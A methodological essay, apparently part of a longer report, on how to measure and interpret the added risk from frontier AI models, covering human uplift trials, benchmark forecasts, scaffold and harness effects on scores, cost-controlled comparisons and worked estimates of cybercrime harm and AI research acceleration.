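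The second comparison has a weakness, because by the second day group A had the model but had also had more time and practice. Suppose the group's average score rose from 30 to 42 points. If the same people would have reached 38 by revising their plans with only a search engine, the model added only 4 of the 12 points. The researchers could have measured the effect of extra time and practice by bringing group B back for a second day without the model.

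The design also has no group that uses an earlier model, though adding one would be simple. On the second day, the researchers could randomly give half of group A the candidate and the other half a baseline model. Both halves would have had the same practice, so the difference in their results would show what the candidate adds.

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement on a measure would count as *material uplift* only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, for both generative and revisionist uplift. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon, where several of the researchers work, then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the test showed no material uplift.

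The expert graders did not know which plans had involved the model. They judged 19% to 69% of the model's instruction to be at expert level, depending on the field. All four fields exceeded the researchers' 10% threshold for this measure, but the model gave material uplift in only one, so expert-level answers alone are poor evidence of uplift.

Requiring both kinds of uplift reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison has a 70% chance of detecting a real effect and the two are independent, both will detect it only 49% of the time. The researchers also corrected for making many comparisons, which makes a real effect even harder to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommend publishing the uncorrected results too. Requiring both kinds also seems too strict when an attacker needs only one, since a model that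 is very good at improving plans could be dangerous even if it is no better than a search engine at starting them.

### Why trials can mislead

**The control group may use AI.** Even accidental use, such as reading AI summaries in search results, lowers the measured uplift. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, but a quarter of the control group uses AI. The control group's success rate rises to 25%, the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15, and researchers need about 150 people per group instead of 80 to detect the difference.

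Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including AI search summaries, on the devices and the network. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people assigned to work without models still reported using AI for help with the study. Excluding those 4 did not change the conclusions, but people may not report all such use. Blocking also makes the control group less like people today, who see AI summaries when they search. Researchers who want a moving baseline should leave the summaries on and record that they did so.

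**Dropouts can distort the result.** Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who missed too many sessions as failures in the main analysis, and the difference between the groups in cell culture was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended regularly, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The second result may be closer to what persistent users can achieve, but the first is safer to rely on because the second depends on who stayed. If the models kept some struggling people from leaving, for example, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

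**Volunteers differ from attackers.** The novices in the laboratory trial could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, while an attacker could do both. But the novices had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and comes first, so future trials should study more realistic attackers.

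This criticism is fair if the trial is treated as a measure of biological risk in general, but it is weaker if a developer's threshold is specifically about novices, as several are. Trials with experts are also hard to run, because few people have the right expertise and recruiting them is expensive. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review from September 2026, says some of Anthropic's evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

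Volunteers may also use models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although the models could analyze them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. To find out whether skill with AI matters, researchers could randomly assign some participants to much longer training.

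**The models may change during the trial.** In the 39-day laboratory trial, participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The result therefore applies to a changing set of models, not to any one of them. The 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the model version, which makes the result easier to interpret but prevents participants from using newer models that attackers may already have. A comparison with a baseline model requires fixed versions, since otherwise the baseline may improve during the trial.

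Even with fixed versions, results can be out of date by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues published theirs almost six months after the last session. Active Site intends to repeat the trial and describes the first one as a baseline for future results. Comparing a new group of AI users directly with the 2025 participants would be risky, because the volunteers, the laboratory staff and the internet will all have changed. A new group without AI would show how much those changes matter. A group using the 2025 models would be even better, if those models are still available.

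Readers can judge these problems only if researchers document the human side of the comparison. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models and found that the methods lacked rigour and adequate documentation.

### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

Developers release models faster than researchers can run large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of past trials to forecast the uplift from a new version. Researchers would fit an equation to models that have both trial results and benchmark scores:

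U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in the forecast when that score rises by one unit. The developer would put a new model's scores into the equation and run a human trial only as an occasional check, or when the forecast crossed a preset threshold. As written, the equation forecasts an uplift ratio of 0 for a model that scores zero on every benchmark, but a useless model should leave people's performance unchanged, which is a ratio of 1. Adding a constant would fix this.

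The results in Anthropic's May 2025 system card allow a small test of the idea.

| Model | Uplift in the trial | Knowledge questions answered better than experts | Creative biology | Long virology task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | 18 of 33 | 0.41 | below 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 17 of 33 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 17 of 33 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The knowledge questions would have predicted uplift poorly. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 answered the same number of them better than experts, but their uplifts were 1.70 and 2.53. Sonnet 4 scored lower than Sonnet 3.7 on creative biology but had higher uplift in the trial. Only the long virology task ranked all three models in the same order as the trial. This may be because both required extended work, but with only three models, one of the three tests could also match by chance.

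With so few trials, an equation can fit past results perfectly and still forecast badly. An equation with a constant and two benchmarks can usually match three results exactly, whatever the benchmarks measure. The uplift figures are also imprecise, since each comes from a group of about ten people or fewer. A better test would be to publish a forecast before each new trial and compare it with the result.

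Forecasts also fail when benchmarks saturate. A straight line through the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 results on the long virology task gives an uplift of about 3.0 for a perfect score, which is the highest it can forecast, however capable a later model is. By the time of Mythos Preview, models were scoring between 0.79 and 1.00 on long virology tasks (*Section 2*). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk have rapidly saturated.

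A forecast for one kind of task may not apply to another. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 1.82 for Opus 4 in a trial on reconstructing a virus, well below its 2.53 in the planning trial. The gap between computer work and laboratory work may be wider. Scale Labs, which took part in the study by Zhang and colleagues, says novices with models consistently outperformed those with internet search on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory trial, the evidence for uplift was much weaker, even though the models did very well on biology benchmarks.

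For now, benchmark forecasts are more useful for deciding when to run another trial than for replacing one. A developer could run a new trial whenever scores rise by a preset amount, when the benchmarks saturate, or when a model gains an ability that no model in earlier trials had.

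## Weighing the gain against added complexity and cost

A candidate may score higher than its baseline because the whole system is more complex, even if the model itself is little better. The added complexity may come from a larger model (more parameters), more computation on each answer (longer reasoning or many attempts), or a more elaborate scaffold (extra tools, a better memory, or several copies of the model in different roles).

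Complexity and cost don't always rise together. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the simplest scaffold averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while one that made the model write a plan first averaged about 6 and produced roughly 40% less text. The more elaborate scaffold therefore used less computation. Model size is also a poor guide to cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two use about the same number of parameters at a time.

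### Why complexity matters to an assessor

Added complexity can produce a gain even when the model stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on the first attempt but over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Retrying helps most when answers are easy to check. An attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in worked, but checking a laboratory protocol may take weeks.

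Complexity also makes a system harder to examine. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that developers update harnesses much more often than they retrain models, and that an update can change which tools a model has, what it remembers and when it stops. An assessor who has studied a model in one version of a harness may know little about how it will behave in the next version.

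Complexity limits who can misuse a system. A larger model needs better hardware, more computation costs more money, and an elaborate scaffold takes skill to build. The skill barrier can disappear as soon as the scaffold's code is public, because anyone can then copy it.

### Dividing a gain between the model and the scaffold

Suppose the old model scored 30% in a simple scaffold and the new model scores 75% in a complex one. The 45-point gain combines the effects of changing the model and changing the scaffold. To separate these effects, assessors need to run both models in both scaffolds.

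| | Old model | New model | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple scaffold** | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| **Complex scaffold** | 45% | 75% | +30 points |
| **Scaffold effect** | +15 points | +25 points | |

The new model adds 20 points in the simple scaffold and 30 in the complex one. The difference between these, 10 points, is the *interaction*, or the extra gain from having the new model and the complex scaffold together:

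interaction = 75 − 50 − 45 + 30 = 10 points

total gain = 20 (model) + 15 (scaffold) + 10 (interaction) = 45 points

The 10 points can't be attributed to the model or the scaffold alone. An assessor who needs only two numbers can split the 10 points equally, which gives the model a total of 25 points and the scaffold 20. This is the same as averaging each effect over the two rows or columns of the table. The equal split is a convention, and the full table is more informative.

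Whether there is an interaction also depends on how assessors measure the gain. The new model multiplies the success rate by 1.67 in both scaffolds, so there is no interaction when the gain is measured as a ratio. The claim that the new model makes better use of the scaffold is therefore true only when the gain is measured in percentage points.

The relevant model effect depends on what attackers already have. It is 30 points if they have the complex scaffold and 20 if they have only the simple one. The scaffold effect also matters for risk, because publishing the complex scaffold raises the old model's success rate by 15 points even if no new model is released.

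An interaction is hard to measure precisely because its estimate combines the errors in four scores. If each cell had separate tasks, assessors would need about 90 tasks per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point model effect, and about 700 per cell for the same chance of detecting the 10-point interaction. Using the same tasks in all four cells usually reduces both numbers.

### What happens with real models

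*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report gains over a bare model but rarely measure how much of the gain comes from the scaffold.

One exception is CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which a model has to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested two Claude models in several scaffolds, including these two:

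| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% |

Starting from Opus 4.5 in OpenCode, changing only the model or only the scaffold gains nothing. Changing both gains 17.9 points, so the whole gain comes from the interaction between model and scaffold. The evidence is weak, because 17.9 points is only seven tasks and Opus 4.5 had extended reasoning switched on in OpenCode but not in the other runs. But an assessor who had used only OpenCode would have reported no improvement.

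CORE-Agent can also be the worse scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in it and 94.9% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI. Even equal scores can hide a large scaffold effect. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so it must have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other.

Starace found that the choice of scaffold changed scores by up to 28 points, with the largest effect for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA tasks. That figure leaves out attempts hit by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The weakest scaffold also had slightly different tools, so the effect isn't purely due to how the scaffolds organise the work. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 gained at least as much from a better scaffold as the two smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that more capable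 models would depend less on their scaffold. Assessors therefore can't assume that the scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

A harness can hide differences between models if it does too much of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes harnesses that perform every critical step and leave the model to fill in templates. Average scores are high, but different models score the same. Finding no gain with such a harness is therefore weak evidence that the new model is no more capable.

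Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can still rise no higher than:

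maximum reliability = M / (M + S/k)

Here M is how much the models' underlying abilities vary, S is how much their scores vary because particular models suit particular scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, the maximum is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, even infinitely many similar tasks would have added at most about 0.1. An assessor with money for more runs will often learn more from a second scaffold than from another hundred tasks.

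### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The games don't involve weapons or hacking, but their results show how easily people can mistake the effect of a changed harness for an improvement in the model.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, this harness keeps hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

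| Model | Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | High | 30.16% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra's best score is about 32.5 points higher than Opus 5's. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.16% would instead give a gain of about 70 points.

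Even the 32.5-point gap partly reflects extra computation, because Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, while ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. With both models at high effort, the gap is 24.6 points, though the companies define these settings themselves, so "high" may not mean the same amount of computation for both. The 70-point figure therefore consists of 24.6 points from changing the model and 45.1 points, almost two-thirds of the total, from changing Astra's harness.

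Nobody can calculate the interaction from these results because the table has an empty cell. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the Strands Agents software, hints at the missing value. It reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in their own harness, which let the model search a log of the game and write and run code. This is a vendor's claim about 25 games, apparently the public ones, so it isn't comparable with ARC Prize's scores. If it is roughly right, though, both models saturate the test in a good harness.

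Journalists have compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's lead is about 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI had already objected to the older model's score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific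 settings keeps comparisons fair.

Both sides have a point, because comparing models requires a different harness from showing what one model can do. But OpenAI compared its improved score with scores that other companies' models had achieved without such help. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.16% is the same mistake.

The better harness, the Provider Adapter, was also cheaper. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 on it and $26,098 on the Standard harness. More reasoning sometimes saved money too. With reasoning switched off, Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $49,791 and scored only 35.2%. But runs on the Provider Adapter are harder to examine, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves, while the Standard harness leaves visible notes.

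### Comparing systems at the same cost

*AI Agents That Matter* did much to establish controlling for cost. Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate coding systems with three simple alternatives on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The first alternative ran the same model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests. The second did the same but made the model's answers slightly more random each time. The third started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only after a failure.

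The most accurate elaborate system did not significantly outperform retrying with added randomness, and one elaborate system cost over 50 times as much. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence that planning, reflection or debugging had caused the gains other people had credited to them. They also argued that evaluators should control for cost even if they don't care about money, because retrying can raise accuracy without any real advance. HumanEval's problems were easy, and the researchers acknowledged that the elaborate methods might still help with harder ones.

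The same check can be applied to the two-by-two example, with some invented prices.

| System | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, simple scaffold | 30% | $0.30 | $1 |
| Old model, complex scaffold | 45% | $1.80 | $4 |
| New model, simple scaffold | 50% | $1.00 | $2 |
| New model, complex scaffold | 75% | $6.00 | $8 |

The old model in the complex scaffold is a poor choice because the new model in the simple scaffold succeeds more often and costs less. The other three systems are on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no system in the table is both cheaper and more successful than any of them.

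If attempts are independent and the user can tell which one worked, retrying removes the advantages of both the complex scaffold and the new model. Up to two attempts by the new model in the simple scaffold succeed 75% of the time, at an average cost of $1.50. Up to four attempts by the old model succeed 76% of the time, for about $0.76. In practice, a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so retries would help less than these figures suggest. Assessors have to run the retries to measure how much they help.

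Later work routinely reports cost alongside other results. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the accuracy and cost of each combination of model and scaffold and marks those on the Pareto frontier. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high effort, although both scored 97.4%. They also found that token counts were a poor proxy for price, partly because some systems reuse stored text at a discount.

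*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies the idea to systems that attack or defend computers. It sets a spending limit for each run and records how much each system had spent when it succeeded, so the success rate at any lower limit can be calculated without running the test again. This works because the systems weren't told their budget, since a system told it had only $2 might have tried a quicker approach.

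### Choosing a system to deploy

A company choosing a system for its own use can decide what level of performance the job requires and take the simplest system that reaches it. If a job needs a 50% success rate, the new model in the simple scaffold is enough. The extra 25 points from the complex scaffold would cost four times as much per success and give the company more software to check.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a well-known argument of this kind in 2019 for *interpretable models*, such as short lists of rules, whose reasoning a person can follow directly. She argued that people should use them for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice and medicine, instead of using an opaque model and trying to explain its answers afterwards. She pointed out that when the data consists of meaningful facts about each case, a simple model is often about as accurate as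 a complex one.

The argument applies only partly to language models, because a smaller language model is still opaque. A shorter scaffold is easier to read and test, so the argument is a reason to prefer simple scaffolds. It is also a reason to ask whether the job needs a language model at all.

Simple scaffolds are often good enough. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on a software engineering test with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, compared with 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that a coding agent with a minimal addition came within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier harnesses on ARC-AGI-3's public games, at about a fifth of the cost.

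The main danger for a deployer is setting the requirement too low, because a system that is adequate on familiar tasks may do worse on new ones. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1, but 89.5% on a second set drawn mostly from other scientific fields, where GPT-5.4 at its highest effort scored 100%. The gap between the two models on the second set is only two tasks out of 19, so it may be chance, but a deployer should test for it before choosing the cheaper system.

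### When a dangerous ability is expensive

A risk assessor can't use the deployer's rule. In the example, the complex scaffold is wasteful for a company that needs 50%, but an attacker may care only that the new model can reach 75%, and a cost of $8 per success would not stop them. Even if each success cost $100,000, the assessor should not dismiss the gain, because the price is likely to fall.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that, for models on the Pareto frontier, the price of reaching a given score on difficult science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Including models off the frontier reduced the fall by almost a factor of two. The frontier figure is more relevant because an attacker can choose the cheapest model that works.

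At that rate, an attack that costs $100,000 in computation today would cost $10,000 to $20,000 in a year and $1,000 to $4,000 in two. If the attackers of concern can spend $10,000, they could afford it in about 12 to 17 months. An assessor can use a calculation like this to estimate how long a developer has to prepare safeguards. For an open-weight model, the developer has to prepare them before release.

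A better scaffold can lower the cost of running a model without changing the model. The harness in *PRO-LONG* used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than the strongest earlier harnesses, and OpenAI's two settings cut GPT-5.6 Sol's output by a factor of six while tripling its score. These savings also spread quickly, as when Strands Agents built its harness on the PRO-LONG research and published the code.

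These figures come from examinations and puzzle games, and the price of a long cyberattack or a biological design task may fall faster or slower, so an assessor should repeat the estimate with current prices. Other costs may barely fall. If an attack needs $20,000 of computation and $500,000 of laboratory equipment and staff, making the computation free would reduce the total by only about 4%. The assessor should then check whether the model helps an attacker do without the equipment and staff, since they are the main barrier.

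## From a measured difference to a judgement about risk

A gain in test scores is not the same as a gain in risk, because expected harm has three terms:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A baseline comparison mainly helps estimate an attack's chance of success. Suppose people attempt an attack 50 times a year, and the candidate model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%.

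| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Candidate, same number of attempts | 50 | 3% | 1.5 | 78% |
| Candidate, twice as many attempts | 100 | 3% | 3 | 95% |

The test shows a threefold rise in the success rate per attempt. But if easier attacks also attract twice as many attempts, the expected number of successes rises sixfold, and the test doesn't measure that increase in attempts. The chance of at least one success (assuming independent attempts) rises by less than sixfold because it can't exceed 100%, but it is the more useful figure when a single success would be a catastrophe.

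Assessors need evidence beyond the comparison of two models to estimate the number of attempts and the harm from each success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. The comparison can sometimes help estimate the harm from each success too, for example if only the candidate model can break into large networks.

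### When a test covers one stage of an attack

Most attacks have several stages, and most tests cover only one or two of them. If an attacker has to complete every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose attackers already succeed at planning 80% of the time. Even if a candidate triples the baseline's score on planning questions, better planning can raise that 80% to at most 100%, which would increase overall success by a quarter. Raising success at a difficult laboratory stage from 10% to 30% would triple overall success.

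An attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. If there are two independent ways of obtaining a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance that at least one works. An assessor who considers only one of them will underestimate the risk.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this reasoning to biological attacks, which they divide into six stages. They judge that models help most with planning, while physical barriers and the need for practical skill still limit attackers' ability to acquire, prepare and release an agent. They also warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening these barriers. They give no overall figure for biological risk because they found no test that covers the whole process, is not yet saturated, and has been validated by several organisations,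 and because sophisticated attacks have been too rare to provide a baseline.

### A worked estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues calculate a figure for cyber attacks, using Claude Mythos Preview as their reference model. They present the figure as an illustration of the method, not as a basis for release decisions.

Their baseline is $500 billion a year in harm from cybercrime, a figure they take from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti. They divide this among ten types of attack and five tiers of attacker. For each type, they assume that the model leads to some extra attempts, some share of these succeed, and each success does as much harm as before. The table groups their ten types.

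| Type of attack | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware (tier 1) | $120bn | 15–20% | 12% | $26.4bn |
| Email fraud and ransomware against small firms (tier 2) | $140bn | 10–15% | 20–30% | $23.3bn |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms (tier 3) | $150bn | 10% | 60% | $18.0bn |
| Elite and state-level attacks (tiers 4 and 5) | $90bn | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.3bn |
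| Total | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

For example, the estimate for ransomware at large firms starts with 50,000 attempts a year. A 10% increase adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed. That gives 3,000 more successful attacks at $4 million each, or $12 billion.

Anterola and colleagues calculated the total of $67.9 billion by assuming that anyone can use the model through a public service and comparing it with a world without AI. For a model as capable as GPT-5.5, the total is $55.9 billion, so Mythos Preview adds only $12 billion. With no contribution from tier 3, the total is still $49.9 billion. They kept the figures for the other tiers the same in these comparisons, but they did not find that weaker models help phishers as much as Mythos Preview does.

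Only one input, the 60% success rate in tier 3, comes from a test of the model. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval is 26% to 88%. Varying the rate across that interval, with the other inputs fixed, moves the total from about $58 billion to $76 billion. Anterola and colleagues also have to assume that the extra attacks on real companies would succeed as often as the model did in the simulation. They get a rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the test figure, when they instead multiply estimated chances of success at each stage of such an attack. They don't resolve this disagreement, and using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

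The $500 billion is an estimate based on surveys of victims and spending on security, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It may include some crime that involved AI, which would make it an imperfect baseline for a world without AI. Everything else is an assumption, including the division among types of attack, the number of extra attempts and the success rates outside tier 3.

Applying the higher success rates only to the extra attempts probably makes the total too low, because it assumes existing criminals would gain nothing from the model. If the success rate for all ransomware attacks on large firms rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm for that type would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

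Anterola and colleagues publish several variations:

| Change to the calculation | Added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9bn |
| Cybercrime baseline of $100bn | $13.6bn |
| Cybercrime baseline of $1,000bn | $135.8bn |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels half of the harm in tiers 1 and 2 | $43.1bn |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels all of it | $18.3bn |
| Model released with open weights | $135.8bn |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3bn |
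| Service for vetted users only | $0.32bn |

They compare these totals with a benchmark of $1 billion from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law's figure refers to damage from a single incident, whereas their totals cover a year of many mostly small crimes, so they use the benchmark only as a guide to scale. A 0.2% rise in cybercrime would reach it, so almost any tool useful to criminals would exceed the benchmark.

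The finding that exposure under public access exceeds $1 billion is fairly robust, since the total would still be $6.8 billion if every estimate of extra attempts were ten times too high. The finding that exposure under vetted access stays below $1 billion is much weaker, because it depends on assumptions about how well vetting works, such as that it removes 99.9% of the added harm from the lowest tier of attackers. Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public-access level to meet the $1 billion threshold, and they say independent auditors would need to establish whether any real system achieves this.

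### When the baseline is a rate of progress

For AI research, the judgement depends on whether AI has sped up progress. Anthropic's threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automated research is largely responsible.

To estimate the pace of progress without AI, Anthropic fits a straight line to its earlier models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, then checks how far new models rise above the line. The index follows the method of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index but uses a different selection of benchmarks. Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend.

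Anterola and colleagues make a similar calculation from Anthropic's scores:

- Baseline: from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
- Recent progress: from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, it rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.
- Ratio: 43.6 / 16.4 ≈ 2.7.

If Anterola and colleagues start from Claude Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.3. Short periods make such ratios unreliable. They also took the scores from a PDF and say the scores are imprecise. If the recent gain were off by two points either way, the ratio would range from 2.3 to 3.0 over the longer period and from 2.6 to 4.0 over the shorter one.

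A ratio above 2 does not by itself cross Anthropic's threshold, because it doesn't show that AI caused the increase or that the increase will last. More computing power or staff could also speed up progress. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for sudden changes in these inputs. They also argue that faster progress could justify stronger safeguards whatever its cause, because defences would have less time to adapt.

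They propose a common threshold for all companies of five times the trend for at least three months. This gives the same extra progress as twice the trend for a year:

(5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year of extra progress

The two tests can still give different results. A company that progressed at twice the trend for five years would gain five extra years of progress without ever crossing the fivefold threshold. A result below five therefore can't show that a company is below Anthropic's threshold.

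The period used for the trend has to stay fixed. Suppose progress is 10 points in the first year, then 15, 22.5 and 33.75 points in the next three. Each year's progress is only 1.5 times the previous year's, so a company that compares each year with the one before will never find a doubling, even though progress in the fourth year is more than three times as fast as in the first.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the company found no lasting doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic judges the model's research abilities to be at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1 and says it is far from replacing the company's researchers and engineers. AI could still have sped up development by less than a doubling, for example by a factor of 1.5, so readers would learn more from an estimate with an interval.

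Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) evaluated the model before release and asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The first question matters because a trend only covers the period before the new model was available to help. METR tested the model on five tasks over 10 business days and did not aim to verify whether Anthropic had crossed any particular threshold.

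Tests of this kind have become less informative as models have improved. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the autonomy tests. Employees can judge whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, but their answers don't measure how fast the company would have progressed without the model.

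### When nobody knows the correct answers

All these comparisons need a way to tell success from failure, and sometimes there isn't one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's science agency CSIRO, offers a framework for such cases when an AI system replaces an existing process. The correct answers may be unknown because outcomes take years to appear, checking costs too much, or records are incomplete. The assessor compares the new system with the old one instead of measuring each system's errors.

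Comparing two systems' answers can show how much their error rates could differ at most, even if nobody knows which answers are correct. Suppose an old and a new system each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and agree on 95. On each of those 95, both are right or both are wrong, so their error counts can differ by at most 5. If the assessor had decided beforehand that a difference of up to 5 errors was acceptable, the new system would pass on these questions. If not, experts would have to find the correct answers to only the 5 disputed questions to learn which system made fewer errors.

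*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares pairs of human evaluators with human-AI pairs in evaluating tenders, the bids that companies submit for a contract. The comparison uses 200 artificial cases and does not rely on correct answers. Its measures include consistency, agreement, fairness and efficiency. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with AI, which the paper presents as clear evidence that the new process is no worse.

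That seems too confident if the 0.2% is a difference in percentage points, because 0.2% of 200 cases is less than half a case. If about 10% of decisions were inconsistent in each group and the samples were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 6 points better to 6 points worse. Using the same cases in both groups could narrow that interval, but the claim would still need a margin.

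Consistency is also a limited substitute for correctness, since a system that rejects every tender is perfectly consistent. A new system that agrees with the old one may share its mistakes. This matters because, as Chen and colleagues note, some long-standing systems are considered safe only by convention.

### Stating the result and its uncertainty

An assessor who multiplies several uncertain figures has to carry the uncertainty through to the result. Take the example in which success triples and attempts double. Suppose the 95% range for the rise in success is 1.5 to 6 times, and the range for the rise in attempts is 1 to 4 times. Multiplying the two lowest and the two highest figures gives 1.5 to 24, which is too wide because both are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. If the two are independent and their errors are symmetrical on a ratio scale, the combined range is:

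6 ÷ 2.7 to 6 × 2.7, or about 2.3 to 16 times

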